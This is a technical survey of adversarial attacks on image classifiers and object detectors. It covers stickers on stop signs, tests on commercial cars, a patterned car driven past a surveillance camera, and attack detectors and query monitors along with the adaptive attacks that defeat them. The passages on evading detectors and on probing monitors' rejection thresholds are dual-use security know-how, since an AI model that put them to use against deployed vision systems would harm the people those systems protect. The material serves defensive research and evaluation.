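An attacker who intercepts images between the camera and the computer avoids the lens, the sensor and the colour processing. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström demonstrated this in 2022 in *A Man-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*. They placed a device between a USB camera and a computer running an object detector, and the device added a universal perturbation to the frames.

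In a live system, a faint perturbation is most likely to work in this setting because the pattern stays aligned with the pixels however the camera moves. Later resizing or compression can still weaken it.

The attacker needs access to the equipment, and with that access could simply replace the video with an old recording. The main advantage of a faint perturbation over a recording is that a guard still sees a live picture that looks normal. The demonstration shows that the attack is technically possible, but not that an intruder would prefer it to replaying a recording. A system that checks whether its video has been altered in transit could also block the attack without recognising the perturbation.

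### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues (2018) computed where to put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier they had full access to would label it "speed limit 45". The attack succeeded in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

These figures apply to an image classifier given an image already cropped to the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data shared by Eykholt's group and reported that the attack did not fool object detectors. Later attacks targeted object detectors directly and did much better.

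A few researchers also tried their attacks on real products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs, made without access to the system's internals, consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving. This one success doesn't show how many other products would fail in the same way.

### Four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that used stickers to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four cars. The cars were from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States. They presented the study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the security conference NDSS in 2025.

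The researchers reproduced three published attacks, including a version of Eykholt's method for object detectors. Because the cars' own models were secret, they computed each attack on two public object detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car recognising both. This gave five targets, and 30 combinations of attack, detector and target. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

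Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), whereas the three attacks had transferred to other models 51.6% of the time on average in their original papers. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and each worked in all three runs. One used Eykholt's method, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original tests. A commercial product can therefore be more vulnerable to a particular attack than the academic models were.

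Wang and colleagues found that the systems in three of the cars kept a sign in memory until the car had passed it, which probably explains many of the failures. The researchers showed each stationary car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there.

With this kind of memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability $f$, independently of the others, then

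$$P_{\text{hide}} = f^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - (1-f)^m.$$

The second formula applies to an attacker who wants the car to report a sign that isn't there and needs to succeed only once. With $f$ = 50% and $m$ = 5, an attempt to hide a sign works about 3% of the time, and an attempt to create a false one works about 97% of the time. Lu and colleagues' majority vote would make both attacks difficult, whereas this memory makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to create a false one.

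Wang and colleagues also applied this reasoning to attacks on object detectors whose weights the attacker knew. They printed three attacks and measured how often each hid a stop sign at distances of up to 30 metres. Eykholt's method worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8%, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6%. For the strongest attack, the average was 87.1% and the estimated chance for the whole approach was 45.1%. The whole-approach estimates may be too low, because an attack that works in one frame is probably more likely to work in the next.

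Memory cannot explain all the failures. One of the four cars did not remember signs in these tests, and none of the six attacks on it worked either. The obvious alternative explanation is that the attacks transferred poorly from the public models. The researchers also had to reconstruct the attacks because none of the original code was public, but their versions did about as well as the originals or better on known models.

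The tests on the cars covered only attempts to hide a sign, the kind of attack that memory makes harder. Wang and colleagues estimated a 64.2% success rate for one method of making a false sign appear to object detectors that the attacker did not know. They did not try this method on the cars, so the low overall success rate there does not show that the cars would resist false signs.

Ordinary tracking, which follows an object for a few seconds, offers less protection. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking in autonomous vehicles makes attacks harder but does not stop carefully made ones.

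### A patterned car and a surveillance camera

In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the media company Donut Media tested a visible, computer-generated pattern on a Flock surveillance camera. They covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with the pattern and drove it past the camera during the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Flock's cameras read licence plates and identify vehicles by features such as make and colour. The pattern was meant to stop the software from recognising the car as a vehicle, while leaving it visible in the recording.

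Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch that the test had proved that the pattern worked. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the camera recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as a car. Carscoops adds that this was a single test and that the video had not yet come out.

Most of the measurements behind the project are digital. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports 31.7 million digital tests. TechSpot reports that Swearingen's system produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source object-detection models tested, including software associated with Flock cameras and Axon body cameras, but this does not mean that one pattern defeated all 11. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that beating a single model was a solved problem and that the search was now for one pattern that works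 on many models.

It is less certain how closely the tested models match the deployed product. The blog post *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that Swearingen extracted a model file from Flock's camera hardware. If so, at least one of the digital tests used software that the company had shipped. The complete product may still combine that model with others or run further analysis on a server, and the company can replace the model in an update.

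A single drive past one camera can't establish a success rate, which would require repeated passes at different speeds and in different light, with the same car unwrapped for comparison. It also hasn't been shown whether the camera could still read the licence plate, which is a separate task from recognising a car. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, calls the results promising but notes significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

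### The access each attack needs

The strongest physical results depended on full knowledge of the model. They include Kurakin and colleagues' printed pictures, Athalye and colleagues' turtle and Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign. Kurakin and colleagues also fooled a phone app that used a different model, but they showed this with only a few pictures and did not measure a success rate. Companies normally keep a product's model secret, but an attacker who can buy or take apart the device may be able to extract it.

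The attacks also require different access to the system. An attacker using stickers or patterned objects only has to place them in front of the camera, but inserting the perturbation into the video requires a device on the cable. A faint perturbation therefore works best where the attacker already controls the image data, for example by uploading a file. None of the trials of commercial products described here used a perturbation too faint to see at close range.

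There is evidence that visible attacks work outside laboratories, but it is limited. The best comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested several products, repeated each run and reported the failures, but their cars moved at 5 mph in good light. Their results support the claim that some products are vulnerable to some published attacks. They are also a reason not to assume that a high success rate on an academic model will carry over to a car on the road.

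## Why are imperceptible perturbations hard to detect?

Imperceptible perturbations often leave traces that a detector can measure, but an attacker who knows what the detector measures can compute a perturbation without those traces. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors for image classifiers and evaded all of them in this way. Detectors have improved since then, but how well they work still depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about them.

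### Four families of attack detector

Most attack detectors for faint perturbations use one of four kinds of evidence, and each relies on an assumption about what a perturbation does.

| Family | What it measures | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Second network | Patterns learned from clean and attacked images | Later attacks will resemble those in training |
| Activation statistics | Distance from the classifier's usual internal activity | Attacked images cause unusual activity |
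| Comparison | Change in the prediction after blurring or coarsening the image | A perturbation is more fragile than the object |
| Confidence scores | How sure the classifier is | A fooled classifier is less sure |

Metzen and colleagues built an early example of a second network that detects adversarial images. They attached a small network to an image classifier whose weights they had fixed. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the small network usually took its input from a middle layer of the classifier. For every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%, it correctly labeled more than 90% of the test images as adversarial or unaltered.

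The detector generalized better to attacks weaker than those it was trained on than to stronger ones. Training on an attack with repeated steps also prepared it for the single-step attack, but not vice versa. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a detector trained on the faintest L2 perturbations did no better than chance. Another detector, trained on perturbations three times as large, was right 78% of the time when tested on the faintest ones, so they did leave detectable traces that the first detector had not learned to find.

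Activation statistics need no attacked images for training. Feinman and colleagues' kernel density method, one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner tested, compares an image with the training images $X_t$ that share its predicted label $t$:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x) - h(s)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $h$ is the activity in the classifier's last hidden layer and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. If the classifier labels a picture "toaster" but $h$ is far from the activity that real toasters cause, the score is low and the attack detector raises an alarm. The Mahalanobis distance, another common choice, measures how far the activity is from the centre of a class, allowing for how much the class normally varies in each direction. Detectors of this kind depend on one particular classifier, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026)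 point out in *GraphRectify* that these detectors may stop working when an operator replaces that classifier.

Detecting perturbations with confidence scores takes the least extra computation, because the classifier has already computed them. The simplest score is the probability of the top label, and the "energy" score combines the raw scores of all the labels. These scores can miss adversarial examples because a fooled classifier may assign a high probability to the wrong label, and an attacker can require high confidence by raising the constant κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

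### Comparing predictions, step by step

Suppose an attacker has perturbed a photograph of a banana, and a detector compares the classifier's predictions before and after blurring the photograph. The figures in this example are invented.

1. The classifier labels the altered photograph "toaster" with 95% confidence. It gives "banana" 3% and all other labels 2%.
2. The attack detector blurs the photograph by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it.
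3. The classifier gives the blurred photograph 10% for "toaster", 85% for "banana" and 5% for the rest.
4. The attack detector adds up the changes: 0.85 + 0.82 + 0.03 = 1.70, out of a possible 2.
5. It compares the total with a threshold. If only 5% of clean photographs change by more than 0.40, a threshold of 0.40 gives a false-positive rate of 5%, and this photograph sets off the alarm.

Blurring works here because neighbouring changes cancel, as they do when shrinking a frame weakens a perturbation. The banana is much larger than the block, so it survives.

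Carlini and Wagner tested this kind of blur as a filter in front of the classifier. The blur undid 80% of their attacks when they computed those attacks without accounting for it. But averaging a 3 × 3 block is equivalent to adding one more layer at the start of the network, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. When Carlini and Wagner did so, the attack needed no larger a perturbation than before.

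That result covers only the filter. To evade a detector that compares the classifier's outputs before and after blurring, the attacker needs an image that the classifier labels "toaster" with similar confidence both times. Such an image is harder to find, but the attacker can search for it by minimizing the sum of the losses for the two versions.

### Why success against known attacks misleads

An attack detector may recognise patterns specific to one attack rather than patterns common to all adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner reproduced Metzen and colleagues' detector network and confirmed that it recognised simple attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, 99% of the time. They then trained and tested it on their own stronger attack, which was not designed to evade the detector. The best version they could train caught 81% of the attacked images but also flagged 28% of the clean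 ones.

A detector can also seem effective because of the images used to test it. One of the ten methods measured components of the image that are weak in clean handwritten digits and stronger in attacked ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are almost always pure black in clean digits but slightly lighter after typical attacks. An attacker can remove the difference by leaving the border unchanged. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have no such border, the method found no difference between clean and attacked images.

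The kernel density method also detected attacks on digits but failed on photographs. For 80% of the CIFAR-10 images, the adversarial version had a higher density score than the original, so it looked more typical of its new label than the original did of the correct label.

Six of the ten methods performed much worse than their inventors had reported, even though the attacker did not tailor the attack to them. Most of the original tests had used weak attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues designed to show that networks behave almost linearly rather than to be a strong attack.

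### Adding the alarm to the attacker's objective

An attacker who knows about a detector can treat its "attack" label as one more label to avoid. Metzen and colleagues tried this on their own detector with the weighted objective described earlier, changing each pixel value by at most one step out of 255. When they put 30% or 40% of the weight on fooling the detector, it did little better than guessing, and the classifier's accuracy was still below 30%.

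Carlini and Wagner used a different formula. Suppose the classifier has $N$ labels with raw scores $z_1(x), \ldots, z_N(x)$, and the attack detector returns a number $D(x)$ that is positive for an alarm and negative otherwise. They combined the two into a single classifier, $G$, with one extra label that means "attack". The ordinary labels keep their raw scores, and the extra label gets the score

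$$z_{\text{attack}}(x) = \big(1 + D(x)\big) \max_{i \le N} z_i(x).$$

If "toaster" has the highest raw score, 10, and $D$ is 0.5, the score for "attack" is 15 and the alarm wins. If the attacker lowers $D$ to −0.2, the score for "attack" drops to 8 and "toaster" wins. The attacker then runs Carlini and Wagner's usual search on $G$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell_G(x').$$

Here $\ell_G$ is the same gap between scores as in their original attack, but computed from the scores of $G$, so the target label must now also score higher than "attack". Any image that gets the target label $t$ from $G$ has both fooled the classifier and evaded detection. This completely defeated Metzen and colleagues' network. The average L2 length of the perturbation rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

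A detector based on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, performed best. It runs the classifier many times (30 in this test) with different parts switched off, and flags the image as an attack if the predictions vary too much. It caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs when the attacker did not know about the detector.

The obvious adaptive attack on this method failed, and the alarm still caught 60% of the altered images. A less persistent evaluation might have stopped there and called the defence robust. Carlini and Wagner found that the measure of variation used probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of $c$ suited the search. They replaced the objective with a sum over several fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off:

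$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

Each term falls as version $j$ becomes more confident in the wrong label. An image that fools all $K$ versions will probably fool another random version too, so the predictions hardly vary. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed perturbations about five times as long as those for the undefended classifier, but these were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

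Of the other nine, five added no protection against an attacker with full knowledge, and most of the rest added little. The two that did best overall, dropout and kernel density, forced attackers to change handwritten digits enough that people might begin to notice.

In a wider re-evaluation in 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including some attack detectors, and got past all of them. The researchers who proposed these defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. Surviving one adaptive attack is therefore limited evidence that a detector works, because a better-designed attack may still succeed.

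### A verifier trained on adaptive attacks

A defender can respond to adaptive attacks by training the detector on them. Metzen and colleagues did this in 2017, computing new attacks against the current version of their detector throughout training. The trained detector correctly classified more than 70% of images as attacked or clean, however the attacker divided effort between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. The attacks in this test changed each pixel value by at most one step out of 255.

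Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested a related idea at a budget of 8/255. They leave the image classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, to check its answers. For each training image $x$ with correct label $y$, they pick a wrong label $r$ and search for

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le 8/255} \; J(f(x'), r) - J(g(x'), y) + 0.05\,S(x', r).$$

$J$ is the usual loss, $f$ the classifier and $g$ the verifier. Reducing the first term moves the classifier towards the wrong label, while the second term favours images on which the verifier misses the correct label. $S$ is small when the classifier's internal activity resembles the wrong label's signature, which is the paper's term for the classifier's activity on clean images of that label. The verifier then trains on these images with their correct labels, as well as on clean images.

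In use, the verifier checks the label that the classifier assigns. If the classifier labels an image "toaster" and the verifier gives "toaster" a probability of 10%, the suspicion score is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. Each label has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean images with that label score above it.

The researchers attacked the verifier and four standard attack detectors on CIFAR-10, using a separate attack aimed at each one's score. They kept only attacks that made the classifier return the chosen wrong label, 1,000 for each run. The table gives averages over three training runs.

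| Attack detector | AUC | Caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Simple classifier on internal activity | 3.0% | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Energy | 1.9% | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Probability of the top label | 2.7% | 0.5% | 99.4% |

The last two columns do not quite add up to 100% because the bypass rate uses each method's calibrated alarm, and the verifier's alarm has a separate threshold for each label. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, the verifier detected only 21.5% of the attacks.

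An AUC near zero is far worse than guessing, which gives 50%. The Mahalanobis distance gave the attacked image a higher suspicion score than the clean one in only about one pair in 180. The attacker had kept lowering this score until the altered images scored as more normal than real photographs.

An operator who reversed the rule and flagged images that look too normal would catch these particular images, but an attacker who expected this could stop lowering the score once it reached the middle of the clean range. Carlini and Wagner did this against the kernel density method, aiming for the score of the median training image. Such an attack would bring the AUC to around 50% and still avoid most alarms.

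The verifier's advantage comes from the adaptive training. Without it, AUC fell from 81.7% to 1.0% in a separate test on CIFAR-10, and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection slightly worse, with an AUC of 79.1% with them and 83.2% for a version trained without them.

Results on two other image collections were similar. The attacker bypassed the verifier 56.9% of the time on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 51.3% of the time on STL-10. Two attack procedures that were not used to train the verifier were no more successful than the one that was, but both used the same L∞ budget.

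An attack with an L2 limit of 3.0 did much better, bypassing the verifier 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10. Image size probably explains the difference. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 values, so even a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of only about 1.7. The L2 attacker could therefore make much larger changes on these datasets than any in the verifier's training. An STL-10 image normally has 27,648 values, and the same calculation gives about 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 was comparatively tight.

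The verifier has to work out the correct label despite the perturbation. This is close to the task of a robust classifier, and a 2022 theorem by Tramèr links the two tasks more generally.

### What other recent attack detectors achieve

Three more attack detectors from 2025 and 2026 report excellent results, but mostly against attackers who did not know about them.

| Attack detector | Evidence used | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
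|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens | 51 statistics of the image | 86% to 99.6% accuracy on attacks not used in training | No test reported |
| Response profiles | Match between the image and 70 descriptions | AUC of 97.7% to 99.95% on CIFAR-10 | Average AUC of 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10 |
| SAEgis | Features inside an image-and-text model | Average F1 score of 97.3%, or 94.4% on a new kind of image | No test reported |

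*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses only the image itself, so it can work with any classifier. It computes 51 numbers, most of which describe how sharply brightness changes and in which directions, while others describe how much fine detail the picture contains. A small program with 1,000 to 30,000 adjustable parameters then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

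Yang and colleagues also argue that attacked images can be separated from clean ones, by proving that if a perturbation moves the 51 numbers far enough, some straight boundary separates the altered image from its original. But the boundary depends on the pair of images, whereas an attack detector needs one rule for all images and never sees the original. An attacker can also look for a perturbation that leaves the numbers almost unchanged, a case the proof doesn't cover.

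In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) study CLIP-type models used as image classifiers. They measure how well an image matches 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles and food, and how these matches change when the image is shifted or blurred slightly. A perturbation that changes the label from "ship" to "truck" may disturb the pattern of matches even if the model gives the wrong label a high probability. The top label's probability was a much less reliable sign of an attack than this pattern, with an AUC ranging from 58% to almost 100% depending on the model, the attack and the images.

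This is the only one of the three with results for an attacker who knows about the detector, but the paper gives few details of the attack, which may have been weak. Under the same procedure, an attack detector based on the Mahalanobis distance kept an AUC of 69.3% on CIFAR-10, whereas in "Learning to Verify" a version of that method fell to 0.6%. The two tests used different models and features, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a stronger attack would lower the 79.3%.

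SAEgis protects a model that describes images in words, so its results do not apply directly to image classifiers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a layer's activity with a few active features from a large set, here 64 out of 32,768. The method selects the 256 features that attacked images activate more than clean ones do, then raises an alarm when an image activates too many of them (*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, 2026). The F1 score in the table combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught.

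The method's success fits Stevinson and colleagues' expectation that perturbations activate features in unusual combinations. Its success also depends heavily on which layers it uses. With features chosen using one attack and tested on a newer one, a single late layer caught only 35% of attacks on one set of photographs, while combining three layers raised this to 99%. An attacker who knew which 256 features the method counted could add them to the attack's objective, as Carlini and Wagner did with other scores.

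### When the attacker knows less

The results for aware attackers assume access to the detector, which few outsiders have. An attacker who does not suspect that a detector exists has no reason to evade it. In that case, the high detection rates against unaware attackers are the relevant results, provided that the tests used strong attacks.

Keeping only the details secret helps much less. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who knew the type of defence and how it had been trained, but had neither the trained version nor its training data. The attacker trained a substitute on other data and created attacks against that. Against a classifier with an extra "attack" label, 98% of these attacks transferred, the same rate as without the defence, and the perturbations were only 4% longer. Against Metzen and colleagues' design, 84% transferred, or 98% if the attacker accepted perturbations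 28% longer.

A defender therefore gains more from hiding that an attack detector exists than from hiding its weights. The detector's existence is hard to hide in a product that visibly rejects images, because an attacker can infer from each rejection that something is checking them.

### Watching the stream of queries

A black-box attacker who probes the target leaves another kind of evidence, a series of nearly identical queries. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack can send about 40,000 versions of one photograph, no two of which differ by more than two pixels. Ordinary users of an upload service have little reason to do this. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed a monitor for this behaviour that does not have to decide whether any single image is adversarial. It keeps a compact record of each account's recent queries and raises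 an alarm when a new one is too similar to several earlier ones.

Monitors of this kind stopped standard black-box attacks almost completely until attackers adapted. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues modified six common attacks. The modified attacks first send test queries to learn how similar two images can be before the monitor rejects one, then keep later queries just different enough to avoid rejection. The changes raised success rates against recent monitors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several image collections.

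The modified attacks use visible rejections, so a monitor that records suspicious queries without rejecting them would give the attacker less information. It would still miss an attacker who computes the perturbation on substitute models and sends the target a single image. Monitoring is also harder with a live camera, because successive frames are nearly identical even when nobody is attacking.

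Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, monitor queries by comparing a batch of recent images with a reference set of clean ones, rather than by looking for near-copies. They test whether the two sets could have come from the same source, measuring how widely the classifier's internal activity varies across the batch and how that activity responds when they add random noise to each image. To set the threshold for an alarm, they repeatedly shuffle the two sets together, split them at random and see how large a difference arises by chance. They accept a false alarm on 5% of clean batches, so the number of false alarms per hour depends on how many batches arrive.

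The method flagged every batch containing ten attacked images when the attacker was unaware of it, and 81.8% of them when the attacker was trying to evade it. With larger batches, it detected at least 99.8% of these evasion attempts. Evasion is harder in larger batches because the attacker has to make the whole batch look normal, and a bias too slight to detect in one image shows up in the average of many.

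An attacker can evade a monitor that checks images in batches by sending fewer adversarial images. Zhou and colleagues tested batches of 50 images with an attacker who was not trying to evade the monitor. They flagged 90% of the batches when 20 of the images were adversarial, but only 35% when 10 were. The monitor also does not identify which images are adversarial, and a harmless change in what users upload can set it off.

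## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying the attacked image correctly?

For small perturbations, detecting an attack is only somewhat easier than classifying the attacked image correctly, even though a detector only has to recognise tampering, while a robust classifier has to name the object in spite of it. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to every perturbation up to size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to every perturbation up to ε/2. That classifier is usually far too slow to run, but it needs no extra training data. Conversely, a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The proof does not work for patches, where a different argument, based on covering parts of the image, shows that detection has a measurable advantage.

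### From an attack detector to a classifier

Tramèr treats the attack detector and the classifier it protects as one rejecting classifier, $g$, which returns either a label or "reject". It is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance ε if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within ε of $x$, either rejects the image or labels it correctly. Rejecting the clean image counts as an error, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

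An ordinary classifier, $f$, must always return a label. Tramèr builds $f$ from $g$ to label an image $\hat{x}$ that an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2, as follows.

1. Run $g$ on $\hat{x}$. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search the images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that $g$ accepts, and return the label $g$ gives it.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

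Suppose each image is a single number, with a clean banana at 0 and a clean toaster at 6. The rejecting classifier labels everything from −1 to 1 "banana" and everything from 5 to 7 "toaster", and rejects the rest. It is robust at ε = 4, because moving the banana by up to 4 never puts it in the "toaster" region.

Now an attacker moves the banana from 0 to 2, a distance of ε/2. The rejecting classifier rejects 2, so $f$ searches from 0 to 4. It finds accepted numbers only between 0 and 1, so it correctly returns "banana". If the attacker moved the banana to 3 instead, $f$ would search from 1 to 5 and find both labels. The rejecting classifier would still raise an alarm at 3, but $f$ could not tell which object the attacker started from.

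The general proof needs only the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Suppose $g$ is robust on $x$ at distance ε and the attacker's image $\hat{x}$ is within ε/2 of $x$. If $g$ accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct. If $g$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must find something, since $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and $g$ accepts it. Any image $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

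$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

so $g$, having accepted $x'$, must have labelled it correctly. The new classifier is therefore correct under attack on every image on which $g$ was robust. Here $d$ can be any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including those given by the L2 and L∞ norms.

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits because the resulting message is invalid. To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. If the sender sent 000, this works for one flipped bit (010 becomes 000) but not for two (011 becomes 111). Tramèr's search for a nearby accepted image corresponds to finding the nearest valid message.

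### From a classifier to an attack detector

In the other direction, an ordinary classifier $f$ that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a rejecting classifier. The rejecting classifier runs $f$ on the image and searches everything within ε/2 for an image that $f$ labels differently. It rejects the input if it finds one and otherwise returns the label.

On the line, let $f$ label every number below 3 "banana" and the rest "toaster", which makes it robust at distance 2. If an attacker moves the banana to 4, $f$ labels it "toaster". The new system searches from 2 to 6, also finds "banana", and rejects the image. It accepts "banana" only below 1 and "toaster" only at 5 or above.

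The proof uses the midpoint between the clean image and the altered one. If the new system accepted an altered image with a wrong label, $f$ would give that same wrong label to every image within ε/2 of it, including the midpoint. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of the clean image, so $f$ could not have been robust at the clean image.

The new system also rejects any clean image that lies within ε/2 of a change in label, so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as the original classifier's robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right even under the strongest attack within the budget.

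The equivalence also means that some known limits on classifiers apply to attack detectors. For certain tasks, researchers have proved that a classifier with high accuracy on clean images cannot also have high robust accuracy. The proof covers even classifiers too slow to run, so Tramèr concluded that a rejecting classifier faces the same trade-off when perturbations can be twice as large.

### What 14 published attack detectors implied

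The theorem helps check whether a claim about an attack detector is plausible. Tramèr took 14 published detectors, converted each result into a robust accuracy with rejection at ε, and compared it with the robust accuracy of the best ordinary classifier at ε/2. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier more robust than any then known.

Some of the papers gave only error rates, so Tramèr used a cautious conversion:

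$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false-positive rate} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{ordinary errors}).$$

One CIFAR-10 system flagged 20% of clean images as attacks, missed 19% of attacks within an L2 budget of 4.0, and mislabelled 5% of clean images. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best ordinary classifier had 10% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0.

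The table gives seven of the comparisons.

| Images | Budget ε | Claimed at ε, with rejection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

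The third row comes from an attack detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019. An L2 budget of 2.9 is enough to change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 13 steps out of 255. If their system correctly classified or rejected 75% of images under every attack within that budget, Tramèr's search would turn it into a classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45. The best classifier at that budget had 30%. Either their system had more than doubled the record for robust classification, or stronger attacks would defeat it.

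One claim about handwritten digits could not have been true, because it covered an L2 budget of 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can usually replace a 3 with a real 8, and no system can then tell that the image was originally a 3.

Researchers usually got such figures because they had tested a fixed set of attacks rather than adaptive ones. Tramèr reads each figure as a claim about the worst possible attack, though some of the papers may not have meant to claim that much. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded some of the 14 detectors in their own tests.

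The same check gives no reason to doubt the results reported for the verifier in "Learning to Verify". It raises false alarms on about 5% of clean images and has a bypass rate of 57.2% at 8/255, so its robust accuracy with rejection is somewhat less than 38%. That is below the 79% that ordinary classifiers had already reached at 4/255 in Tramèr's comparison.

### The best robust classifiers today

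Tramèr's comparisons depend on how good robust classifiers were in 2021, and they have improved since. Nearly all of them rely on adversarial training, which looks for the weights θ that keep the loss low under the worst perturbation of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The training program attacks each image with about ten steps of projected gradient descent, then adjusts the classifier's weights to classify the altered image correctly. Each training step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

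RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks these models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaderboard's best results.

| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Same model, clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
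| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All three records and the newest model on the leaderboard date from 2024. The records come from one method, *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained model and suppresses small variations in its internal features. They may be slightly too high, because when *MeanSparse* tested a smaller model against an attack that took the suppression into account, accuracy fell below its level under ordinary projected gradient descent.

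The choice of attack affects every entry. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new tests of leaderboard models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures at a perturbation size of 4/255. One model classified 48.4% of the pictures correctly under 100 steps of projected gradient descent but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

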